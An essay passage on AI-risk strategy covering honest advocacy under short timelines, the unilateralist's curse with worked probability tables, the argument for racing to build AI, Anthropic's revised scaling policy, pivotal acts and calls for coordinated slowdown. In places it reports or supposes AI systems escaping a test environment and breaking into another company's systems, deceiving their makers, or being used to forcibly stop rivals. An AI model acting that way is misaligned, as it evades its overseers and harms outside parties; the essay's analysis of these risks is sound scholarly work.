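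Suppose a lie gains an advocate 1 unit of good now but does 0.2 units of harm a year through lost trust. If catastrophe is two years away, the harm totals 0.4 units and the lie is worth telling. If it is 20 years away, the harm totals 4 units and the lie isn't worth telling. An advocate who thinks the two equally likely should expect 2.2 units of harm and tell the truth. The lie is worth telling only if she is more than 83% sure that catastrophe is two years away. Lifland and colleagues weren't that sure that even the technology would arrive within two years, let alone the catastrophe.

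A more damaging reply is that some benefits of trust arrive quickly. If a laboratory discovers that its model is trying to escape, the people who understand the evidence may have a few days to persuade a chief executive to shut it down, or to persuade two governments to reach an agreement. They won't have time then to build a reputation for honesty. The slow benefits of honesty, such as a better culture, lose their value as catastrophe approaches, but the ability to get an urgent warning believed becomes more valuable.

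The objection also undermines itself if people know about it. Suppose researchers are honest except when they think a catastrophe is close. When one of them announces that a catastrophe is close, listeners can't rely on what he says, because either he means it and is no longer bound by honesty, or he doesn't mean it and is already lying. The policy therefore makes researchers hard to believe in the emergency it is meant for. To avoid this, they would have to keep the policy secret for years from colleagues who know them well and have read the same arguments.

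Others may trust someone more if her honesty doesn't depend on a calculation. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* observes that people find it easier to trust someone who abhors lying than someone who is protecting a reputation for honesty. It suggests that even Christiano's kind of integrity may leave some doubt, because a person who holds it for its results might one day encounter an argument that the results have changed, such as the argument that a catastrophe is near. If the essay is right, consequentialists have a reason to become people who wouldn't lie even when the consequences seemed to favour it.

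Yudkowsky allowed that there might be an argument about breaking one's ethics if doing so would actually save the world, which would include telling a lie that one knows will save everyone. But he thought that no extreme and unethical act would save the world in real life, and that people who turned to one were asking him to give up his ethics and fail anyway. He concluded that his pessimism made him relatively safe to be around. By the same reasoning, someone more hopeful who thinks he has found the one deception that will work is less safe.

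## The unilateralist's curse

People with good judgement and no selfish motives can still do harm as a group if each of them is free to act alone. Suppose ten researchers know the same dangerous result and all want what is best for humanity. Nine correctly think that publishing it would do more harm than good, but the tenth, whose judgement is the least accurate, publishes it and so decides the matter for everyone.

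In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) gave the name "unilateralist's curse" to the tendency for harmful acts to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning agents can do them alone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but only one had to do it for them to spread and destroy large areas of farmland.

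### The model

Suppose N agents are each considering the same act. Its true value to everyone is V*, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each agent forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V* is negative, an agent wrongly acts only if her error is larger than −V*, so she holds back with probability F(−V*). If the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The probability that at least one of them acts is therefore

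P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If an act has V* = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the act is worth doing.

| Agents able to act | Chance that someone does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

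The individual agents have no bias towards acting, since each is as likely to underestimate the action's value as to overestimate it. The group acts too often because the agent with the highest estimate decides, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Bostrom and colleagues took the idea from what economists call the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to pay too much because they overestimated the item's value the most.

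The chance that someone acts is much lower when the act is very harmful. With five agents, it falls from 58% at V* = −1 to 11% at −2 and less than 1% at −3. But this scale measures harm relative to the size of the agents' errors, and people make very large errors when they estimate how one act would change the risk from AI. An act could cause a great many deaths in expectation and still count as only mildly harmful on this scale.

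The reverse problem arises when an act needs everyone's agreement, such as a treaty that takes effect only after every signatory ratifies it. The most pessimistic agent then decides the outcome. If five agents consider an act with V* = +1, each has an 84% chance of approving it, but all five approve only 42% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cited the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example, though they noted that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement about the common good.

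In *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (2020), Davis pointed out that the curse also applies to people who try to stop others from speaking. Someone who persuades a website to remove an essay because it might be dangerous is also acting on one person's estimate, so it is hard to say in general which side should give way. People will publish too much if one person's approval is enough and too little if everyone has to approve.

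### Talking, correcting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity and described three ways to follow it. The principle applies to people who care about the common good and could each act, or block an act, alone. Each should become less willing to do so, by just enough that the group would no longer be expected to act or block too often.

In the collective deliberation model, agents share their evidence and reasoning. If five agents with independent errors average their estimates, the chance that they go ahead with the harmful act falls from 58% to about 1%. This is the best method when it is available, but the agents may not know who the others are, or may still disagree after a full discussion. When the question is whether to reveal a secret, discussing it widely may give the secret away.

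In the meta-rationality model, each agent corrects her estimate of the act's value without talking to the others. Her choice matters only if nobody else acts, since otherwise the act happens anyway. So she should ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. If the others are about as well informed as she is, their restraint is strong evidence that her estimate is too high.

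The paper calculates how much higher an agent's standard for acting should be when others could also act, under specific assumptions. Before the agents see any evidence, the act's possible values follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Each agent then gets her own evidence, with an independent, normally distributed error that also has a variance of 1. The agents all know this, know how many of them there are, and use the same rule. An agent on her own should act if her evidence points to any value above zero. If there are two agents, each should act only if her evidence points to a value of at least 0.54, and if there are four, at least 1.

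An agent acting alone whose evidence pointed to a value of 1 would expect the true value, V*, to be 0.5, because she would give equal weight to the evidence and to her starting estimate of zero. If three others could also act, she should expect about zero once she assumes that they all saw less favourable evidence. If all four use the threshold of 1, the chance that someone carries out an act with V* = −1 falls from 50% to 9%. However, an act with V* = +1 then goes ahead 94% of the time instead of almost always.

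In the moral deference model, people keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Their simplest example is a rule that only the tallest person may decide. This works fairly well, though it sounds absurd, because an arbitrarily chosen person's errors are no more likely to favour acting than holding back. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or, where a vote is impossible, acting only if one thinks a majority would approve.

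The differences are large with five agents, independent errors and no change in the standard each agent uses.

| Rule | Harmful act (V* = −1) goes ahead | Useful act (V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Any two may act together | 18% | 99.7% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The group averages its estimates | 1% | 99% |
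| Any one may block | 0.01% | 42% |

Most of the benefit of a vote comes from needing a second and third person to agree. Even a rule that requires only two people to agree prevents more than two-thirds of the harmful acts and almost none of the useful ones. But the rule fails in a large group. With 20 agents, there is an 85% chance that at least two wrongly favour the act, so someone who keeps asking colleagues until one agrees learns very little from that agreement.

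### Can careful people manage alone?

*The Unilateralist's Curse* describes agents who act on their own estimates without correcting them. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* analyzes what fully rational agents would do if they couldn't talk to each other. In its model, each agent can write up a dangerous discovery or stay silent, and one paper is enough to make it public. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agent's private impression of which it is has a fixed probability of being right.

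Acting on one's own impression can't be a stable solution. If everyone else does so, an agent whose silence would keep the discovery secret can infer that all the others thought publication was bad, so she should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, they all stay silent whatever they think, so she can infer nothing from the others' silence and should publish if her own impression is favourable. The stable solution is for agents with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time, with a probability that makes publishing and staying silent equally good.

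If 15 agents can each publish a paper, and each is right 75% of the time about whether it is useful or harmful, rational restraint means that an agent who thinks it is useful publishes it with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper is then published 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all the agents act on their impressions. A useful paper goes unpublished 18% of the time. If the agents could consult each other, a majority vote would get either kind of case wrong less than 2% of the time.

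A commenter on *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* thought it proved Bostrom's point rather than rebutting it. That seems right, since Bostrom and colleagues recommend, among other methods, correcting for what other people's restraint implies. The essay accepts their formal result and mainly corrects the impression that more agents always mean more mistakes.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if identical agents who can't communicate all follow the best strategy they could share, no single agent can improve the expected result by acting on her own view instead, even though everyone else is being careful. Where the strategy involves chance, as in the example of the 15 agents, a lone departure may do no harm either, but the benefit of the shared strategy disappears if many agents depart from it.

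### What people do in experiments

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen et al., 2024) reports eight experiments, with 1,518 participants, on how people actually make decisions. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to hypothetical scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. In every experiment, participants shared a goal but had different information, and one person's decision could bind the rest.

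Participants often acted when acting looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more, so they usually acted too often. But they also didn't want to be solely responsible if things went badly, and sometimes held back from an act that looked worthwhile. This reluctance reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

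One of the games used two boxes, one of which held a prize. The group opened box A unless at least one member insisted on box B. Each player got a private hint and was told how likely it was to be correct. Baldava's simulation *Unilateralist* fits simple formulas to the data from this game. With three players and a prize of one cent, people needed to be about 76% confident before insisting on B, close to the best threshold of 75%. With 40 players, their threshold was still only about 77%, while the best threshold was about 96%. A prize of one dollar raised their threshold by about four percentage points.

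The experiments suggest that people notice the stakes but hardly notice how many others could act. Overlooking the number of others is the more worrying of the two mistakes, because large AI companies employ hundreds of people who could each leak something important. However, a choice over a one-dollar prize isn't much like a decision about human extinction, and someone risking prison or their career might well be more cautious.

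Studies of auctions give mixed evidence on whether practice helps people avoid the winner's curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites research from 2003 in which firms bidding in US federal auctions corrected for the curse impressively well. Participants in laboratory experiments often fail to correct for it. In a 1994 experiment reanalysed in *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), participants bid 3.78 on average in the condition designed to produce the curse, where fully rational bidders would have bid about 3.00. The firms had money at stake and could learn from earlier auctions, whereas someone deciding whether to leak a secret about AI has probably never made such a decision before.

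### Publishing under a deadline

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might allow an explosion of unprecedented power. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were making the same discovery. He decided to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. According to Bostrom et al., he set off Britain's atomic bomb project by confiding in colleagues. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

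Rotblat had good reasons in 1939, and Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know that he was wrong. But his case shows how a deadline affects a decision to share dangerous knowledge. Fear of a German bomb made disclosure look urgent, and he couldn't take it back when his estimate of the danger changed.

A researcher who expects superintelligence within two years could be in a similar position. Suppose she works at an AI company and finds a method that would let outsiders detect deceptive behaviour in AI models, but would also help them build more capable ones. She thinks publication would do more good than harm. Several colleagues also know about the method, and none has published it.

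A short timeline makes the curse worse if haste makes everyone's errors larger. If the typical error doubles in size, each agent's chance of wrongly favouring an act whose true value V* is −1 rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five agents acts rises from 58% to 84%. An agent may also have no time to hold a proper vote, or even to find out who else knows.

But she can correct her own estimate within an afternoon. She can ask what it would mean if she were the only one willing to publish, or guess how her colleagues would vote. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, adds that being the first to act is evidence of acting too early. If others with the same aims expect to do the same thing later, the person who acts first is probably the one who most underestimates the value of waiting.

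The same essay considers ten organisations, each with a 10% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful campaign. All ten hold back only 35% of the time. If criticism from inside and outside each organisation reduces the error rate to 3%, they all hold back 74% of the time, with most of the improvement coming from outside criticism. Even then, at least one organisation acts about a quarter of the time.

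The researcher may worry that she will miss a chance to reduce the risk if she waits. In the simple model, her restraint rarely prevents publication when publishing is a good idea. If V* is +1 and four colleagues will act on their own estimates, at least one of them will publish over 99.9% of the time even if she doesn't. If V* is −1 and she has wrongly decided to publish, her restraint cuts the chance of publication from 100% to 50%. This difference depends on her colleagues being as free to act as she is, and they may be too frightened or too busy.

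It also helps to agree on a procedure before anyone needs it. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work. Stopping first gave them time to do this. Researchers who expect a crisis in AI soon have a stronger reason than most to settle in advance who decides about dangerous results, because they won't be able to organise a conference like Asilomar during the crisis.

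People often can't agree whether publishing something was a mistake, even afterwards. One team synthesised horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, and published the work. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the curse, with one team doing what others might rightly have left alone. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, thought such experiments would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits who could misuse them, and noted that one stated purpose of the work was to develop a smallpox vaccine. If specialists still disagree about the effects of a paper that has already been published, an AI researcher who has to predict the effects of her own paper under pressure should expect a large error.

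### When everyone makes the same mistake

A vote or discussion helps little unless people make different mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues noted that voting reduces bias only if individual biases are at least partly independent. People who worry about AI often read the same essays, work for the same few organisations and learn of new evidence from the same reports. If METR's study of Anthropic is misleading, for example, it has misled Lifland and all his colleagues in the same direction.

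The model can include a shared error that makes every agent overestimate the value of a harmful act by the same amount, on top of their independent errors. The act again has V* = −1, and there are five agents.

| Shared overestimate | One agent approves | At least one of five approves | A majority of five approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 97% | 50% |
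| 2 | 84% | over 99.9% | 97% |

With no shared error, the vote nearly always stops the act. With a shared overestimate of 1, which exactly offsets the harm, the vote does no better than a coin toss. With a shared overestimate of 2, the majority nearly always approves, and adding voters from the same community makes approval even more likely. The members may find their agreement reassuring, even though it comes mostly from their shared mistake.

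Raising one's own standard doesn't remove a shared error either. Four agents who use the paper's threshold of 1 carry out the harmful act 9% of the time if their errors are independent. If they all overestimate its value by 1, the figure rises to 50%, the same as with no correction.

Shared errors can also favour inaction. Employees of an AI company may all believe that their employer is more responsible than its rivals, and so reject a disclosure that would do a lot of good. People who would have disagreed may already have resigned. Bostrom and colleagues raised a similar worry about limiting a vote to those able to act, since some people can't act because they thought the project was a bad idea and stayed out of it. They considered extending the vote to everyone competent to judge, or to everyone the act would affect.

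A reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gave an extreme example of many people taking their opinion from one source. If 90% of a population follows the same guru, an act he favours has majority support, but that majority represents one person's opinion. If the other 10% reached the opposite conclusion in many different ways, their agreement would be better evidence. The reader recommended that people develop their own views but combine them when choosing important actions.

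A researcher with a secret may get a better check on her plan from one computer security specialist who expects AGI in 2045 than from five friends who expect it in 2027. She doesn't have to accept his timeline. If he also thinks the plan would work and do little damage, the case for it at least doesn't rest entirely on assumptions her friends share. If he thinks the plan makes sense only if AGI is two years away, she has learned how much the case for it depends on that date.

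### Ellsberg and the silence of colleagues

Bostrom and colleagues admitted that their principle might have done harm in the past. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted against them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those officials and followed the result, he would have kept the papers secret.

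One answer is to widen the imagined vote to include people outside the government, many of whom would have wanted to see the papers. That vote would support Ellsberg's leak, but this approach lets a potential leaker choose the electorate that suits him. A reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gave a better answer, which is that the case doesn't fit the model. The model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, and many of the officials who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers exposed.

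How much an employee can infer from colleagues' silence therefore depends on why they are silent. Suppose that a disclosure is as likely to be good as bad, and that an employee thinks it is good, an impression with a 75% chance of being right. Four equally reliable colleagues know the same facts and have said nothing. If each would have spoken out on a favourable impression, their silence lowers the chance that disclosure is good from 75% to under 4%. But if fear of prosecution or losing their jobs would have kept each of them quiet 90% of the time even with a favourable impression, the chance falls only to 71%.

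Whistleblowers can often learn why their colleagues have stayed silent. They have good reason to hold back if a colleague who has read the evidence explains why disclosure would backfire, but hardly any if the colleague mentions only his mortgage. Employees at an AI company may own shares that would lose value in a scandal, so their silence deserves less weight than that of the scientists in Bostrom's model.

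*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues more broadly against the principle. It cites people who did good by acting alone, such as Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. The essay argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the habit of following the crowd already discourage people from acting alone, so a general rule of conformity would mostly slow progress. It adds that when an act really is dangerous, critics should explain what harm it would do.

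Schindler and Tubman are weak evidence about the curse, because the people who opposed them didn't share their goals. Galileo is a better case for the essay, and Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) used him as an example in an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*. But other astronomers could check what he published and correct it if he was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues also suspected that people remember unilateral successes more easily than failures, which may explain why lists of heroes are so easy to write. Still, a few great successes could outweigh many small failures.

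Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that the essay's main historical claim might be true. If people in the past were far too deferential, the curse may have done good by pushing them closer to the right amount of independence. Whether anyone should now become more cautious depends on how strongly other pressures in their field already restrain them. An employee who would go to prison for leaking a memo already has a strong reason to hesitate, while someone who can anonymously post a method for making AI more capable has very little to stop him.

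Several readers replied that technology has changed what one mistake can do. One of them wrote that if the inventor of the machine gun had kept it to himself, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some inventions might now end human history. Another reader answered that people in every age could have said much the same. The disagreement matters less if we look at the particular act instead of the age. Society can survive and correct an unfounded accusation against an AI company, but nobody can recall a dangerous technique once thousands of people have downloaded it. In the discussion of *The heckler's veto*, one participant said similarly that voting on posts after publication teaches people to do better next time but can't make private information private again.

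Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that society already handles many such cases. A chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests exist to find those effects. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people expect to fail, since the market will stop most of the bad ones. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most where no such checks exist, as with rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he said that future AI falls into all three categories.

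His argument gives a leaker a practical reason to care who receives the information. If an employee takes evidence of a concealed danger to a regulator or a legislative committee, other people can check it before anything irreversible happens, so her own error matters less. A journalist may provide a similar check, but a newspaper that wants the story isn't a neutral judge, and if it declines, she can try another. Bostrom and colleagues noted that the more journalists have access to a piece of information, the more likely one of them is to publish it, so an employee who approaches ten newspapers in turn recreates the curse among their editors.

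## Building AI first, and pivotal acts

A company that builds a dangerous AI system acts on its own judgement, like an employee who leaks a secret. It doesn't need the consent of its rivals or of the public that would share the risk. AI company leaders often defend this with an argument much like the one from imminent catastrophe. They say that someone will soon build the technology anyway, so a careful company should get there first, even at a risk it would otherwise refuse to take.

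### The argument for getting there first

The argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will largely determine how dangerous it is.
3. We would be more careful than the others.
4. Our care would remove more danger than our joining the race adds.

If the first premise is true, the world faces the risk whether or not the company takes part, so the company does not seem to be imposing that risk on anyone.

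Sam Altman made this argument in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that December. Altman is now its chief executive, and Musk runs a competing AI company.

Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, which he runs. In a January essay covered in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that humanity was entering a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless.

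In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the crudest version of the argument, denying that Anthropic's strategy meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wants a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that good practices are affordable and rivals copy them. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this approach works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

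So Amodei relies mainly on setting an example for other companies, but he still relies on coming first among countries, since he wrote in the same essay that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI before democracies do. OpenAI takes a similar view. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and mentions countries' growing stake in having the most capable systems.

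### How racers make one another's premise true

Suppose companies A and B can each build powerful AI. Each thinks its own system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival's a 20% risk. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and rushing adds three percentage points to the risk from either system. If both wait for better safety methods, the risk is 5%.

| Who is judging | One company stays out | Both race | Both wait |
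|---|---|---|---|
| A, if it leaves the field to B | 20% | 18% | 5% |
| B, if it leaves the field to A | 20% | 18% | 5% |
| An outsider who thinks them equally careful | 15% | 18% | 5% |

By their own figures, A and B are each right to race rather than leave the field to the other, because each believes it is the more careful company. They can't both be right about that. The outsider estimates that the race has raised the risk by three points, while each company thinks it has lowered the risk by two. Everyone would prefer both companies to wait, but each races because the other does.

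In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, induces others to run both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place.

The objection shows that the first premise describes the racers' own choices, which an agreement could change. A company that relies on the premise therefore has a duty to seek such an agreement, and it can't honestly call the race inevitable while resisting one. But the objection doesn't prove that A should quit, because if B would race anyway, A's departure changes only who wins.

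The third premise is also suspect because everyone racing to build AI has a motive to believe it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", since regulation shapes what companies find profitable. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Amodei may be entirely sincere, but Yudkowsky meant his warning about corrupted hardware for sincere people.

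The case for joining also gets weaker as the field gets more crowded. If A has one rival and an even chance of winning, its entry cuts the risk from 20% to 15%, not counting any risk added by haste. Joining is then justified if haste adds no more than five points. If A has four rivals and a one-in-five chance, its entry cuts the risk only to 18%, so haste can add no more than two. A crowded field makes it more certain that someone will build the technology, but it also gives a more careful entrant less influence over the outcome.

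Amodei's version can partly avoid this problem. If A's example lowers the risk from each of the four rivals from 20% to 17%, its entry cuts the overall risk to 15.6%, which justifies up to 4.4 points of added risk from haste. There is some evidence of such an effect. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But nobody has measured how much Anthropic has improved its rivals' safety or how much it has sped them up.

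### The pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI, Anthropic once committed under the policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next defined level of capability. Leahy and Gabe attacked this kind of policy in 2023.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It instead provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as a move from a fixed trigger to more flexible responses.

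Anthropic's main reason was again the build-first argument. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as writing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

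Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning a promise under commercial pressure. That pressure was foreseeable, since Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and the pledge mattered only if the company would keep it even at a commercial disadvantage. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release a model whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. But he gave it credit for saying so, because he thought openly withdrawing a commitment showed more integrity than silently breaking it later.

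*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had specifically warned that the company might remove key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The defence concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

Given that warning, Anthropic did not literally break its word, but Christiano's test is stricter. Some employees presumably joined because of the pledge, and some officials may have thought it made a law less urgent. Anthropic should have asked whether these people would have relied on the pledge if they had known that competition would be enough to end it. The company may still be right that a pause by one developer would achieve little. But its rivals have hardly any reason to slow down if it can rewrite its promise when they speed up.

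OpenAI had a different safeguard, a nonprofit board that could dismiss its chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board was using its lawful powers, and a law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to concerns about safety or the pace of development, although some people cite it as drastic action over AI risk.

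### Why some people thought a pivotal act necessary

Building powerful AI first wouldn't prevent a catastrophe if another company could build a dangerous system a year later. A pivotal act is a single action that would stop anyone else from building dangerous AI, and proponents usually imagine using powerful AI to carry it out. A common example is using an AI to destroy the factories that make advanced computer chips.

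In a discussion with Yudkowsky in late 2021, the safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised what Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier debate. According to his summary, developers will keep improving AI until they reach AGI, and then either the AGI destroys the world or someone uses it for a pivotal act before a careless developer destroys the world. An act that large needs an AI that can plan far ahead, foresee obstacles and find ways around them. Training doesn't fix what those plans are for, so an AI capable of a pivotal act could also destroy the world.

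Yudkowsky rejected the hope that a weaker, safer AI would be enough, perhaps by helping researchers make later systems safe. He compared asking for safely weak systems that do world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water". He said that if help with reading scientific papers could prevent extinction, people should already be spending at least $50 million on humans to provide it. Better tools for looking inside an AI might only give its makers stronger evidence that it was planning to kill them, without showing them how to change its plans.

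Shah was more hopeful, and thought several methods might keep AI safe up to the capability level needed for a pivotal act, even if they failed beyond it. For example, an AI that only proposes plans can't cause extinction unless the plans are so complicated that the people carrying them out don't foresee the result. He also thought it quite possible that an AI's goals would turn out good enough without much special effort.

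If Yudkowsky is right, anyone who attempts a pivotal act must first solve the problem of making powerful AI safe, under time pressure, and must be correct in believing they have solved it.

### Critch's objections

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that a plan for an AI company to shut down its competitors by force does damage long before anyone can carry it out. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted this to happen, and many more who joked about it.

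An organisation with this plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Its members will find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which will stop wanting to work with them. As the organisation grows, its members will also begin to suspect one another, because a newcomer who questions the plan may look like an outsider. If they ever get the technology, they will be most likely to act rashly then, because they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves.

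Rivals will also hear of the plan, if only from former employees. A company that expects a competitor to destroy its equipment, and perhaps hurt its staff, has a strong reason to reach AGI first, so it will take more risks and spend less time on safety. The plan therefore worsens the reckless competition it was meant to end. The act itself would also be dangerous, because the AI carrying it out might be deceiving its makers.

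Critch accepted that AGI could cause extinction, and that somebody would probably build an unsafe AGI if the world let other projects continue after the first safe one. But he denied that the company that built the first one therefore had to stop the other projects itself. He thought the company would probably develop surprising capabilities well before AGI, which it could show to influential outsiders who could then help bring in regulation. He also thought that humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but he objected to AI companies doing so.

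Several readers defended the people he was criticising. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that someone who can't persuade the United Nations to care gains nothing by saying the job belongs to it. On this view, advocates of pivotal acts have considered regulation but expect it to fail, and think a desperate technical plan is slightly more likely to work. Another reader thought that the less political ability people have, the more technical ability they need, and vice versa, but that any realistic strategy needs some of both.

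Another reader doubted the premise that Critch had granted, arguing that the first safe AI could help people defend themselves, for instance by producing vaccines quickly, or deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people. Acting against an actual attack breaks far fewer norms than destroying every rival in advance. The reader admitted that a careful project might lose its lead while it spent time on safety.

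In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through many separate acts. This takes more coordination, but he thought it might be more feasible and would require less extreme risk-taking.

The plan's defenders are right that saying governments are better placed to act doesn't make them act. But the costs Critch described begin as soon as people adopt the plan, and its benefits depend on an AI that nobody yet knows how to make safe. The plan is worth those costs only if governments are nearly certain to do nothing, even after they have seen what the technology can do.

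### Slowing down together

Governments had a chance to see it in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A week later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

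The letter's signatories want a way to slow automated research, but they aren't calling for anyone to use it yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted how much the signatories disagreed. One from Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach is better than panic in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter in statements to CNN (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

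Amodei's September essay went further and supported slowing down. He had thought this made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development, and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. In his view, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

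He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

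Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, which is the kind of copying Amodei hopes for. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

Governments were less receptive. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a Chinese official would have had some reason to agree. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and said that a slowdown mustn't let Beijing overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

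Still, the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and an accord it drew up with AI companies recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators. As Critch had expected, alarming evidence prompted people outside the industry to act, though they haven't yet imposed any limits.

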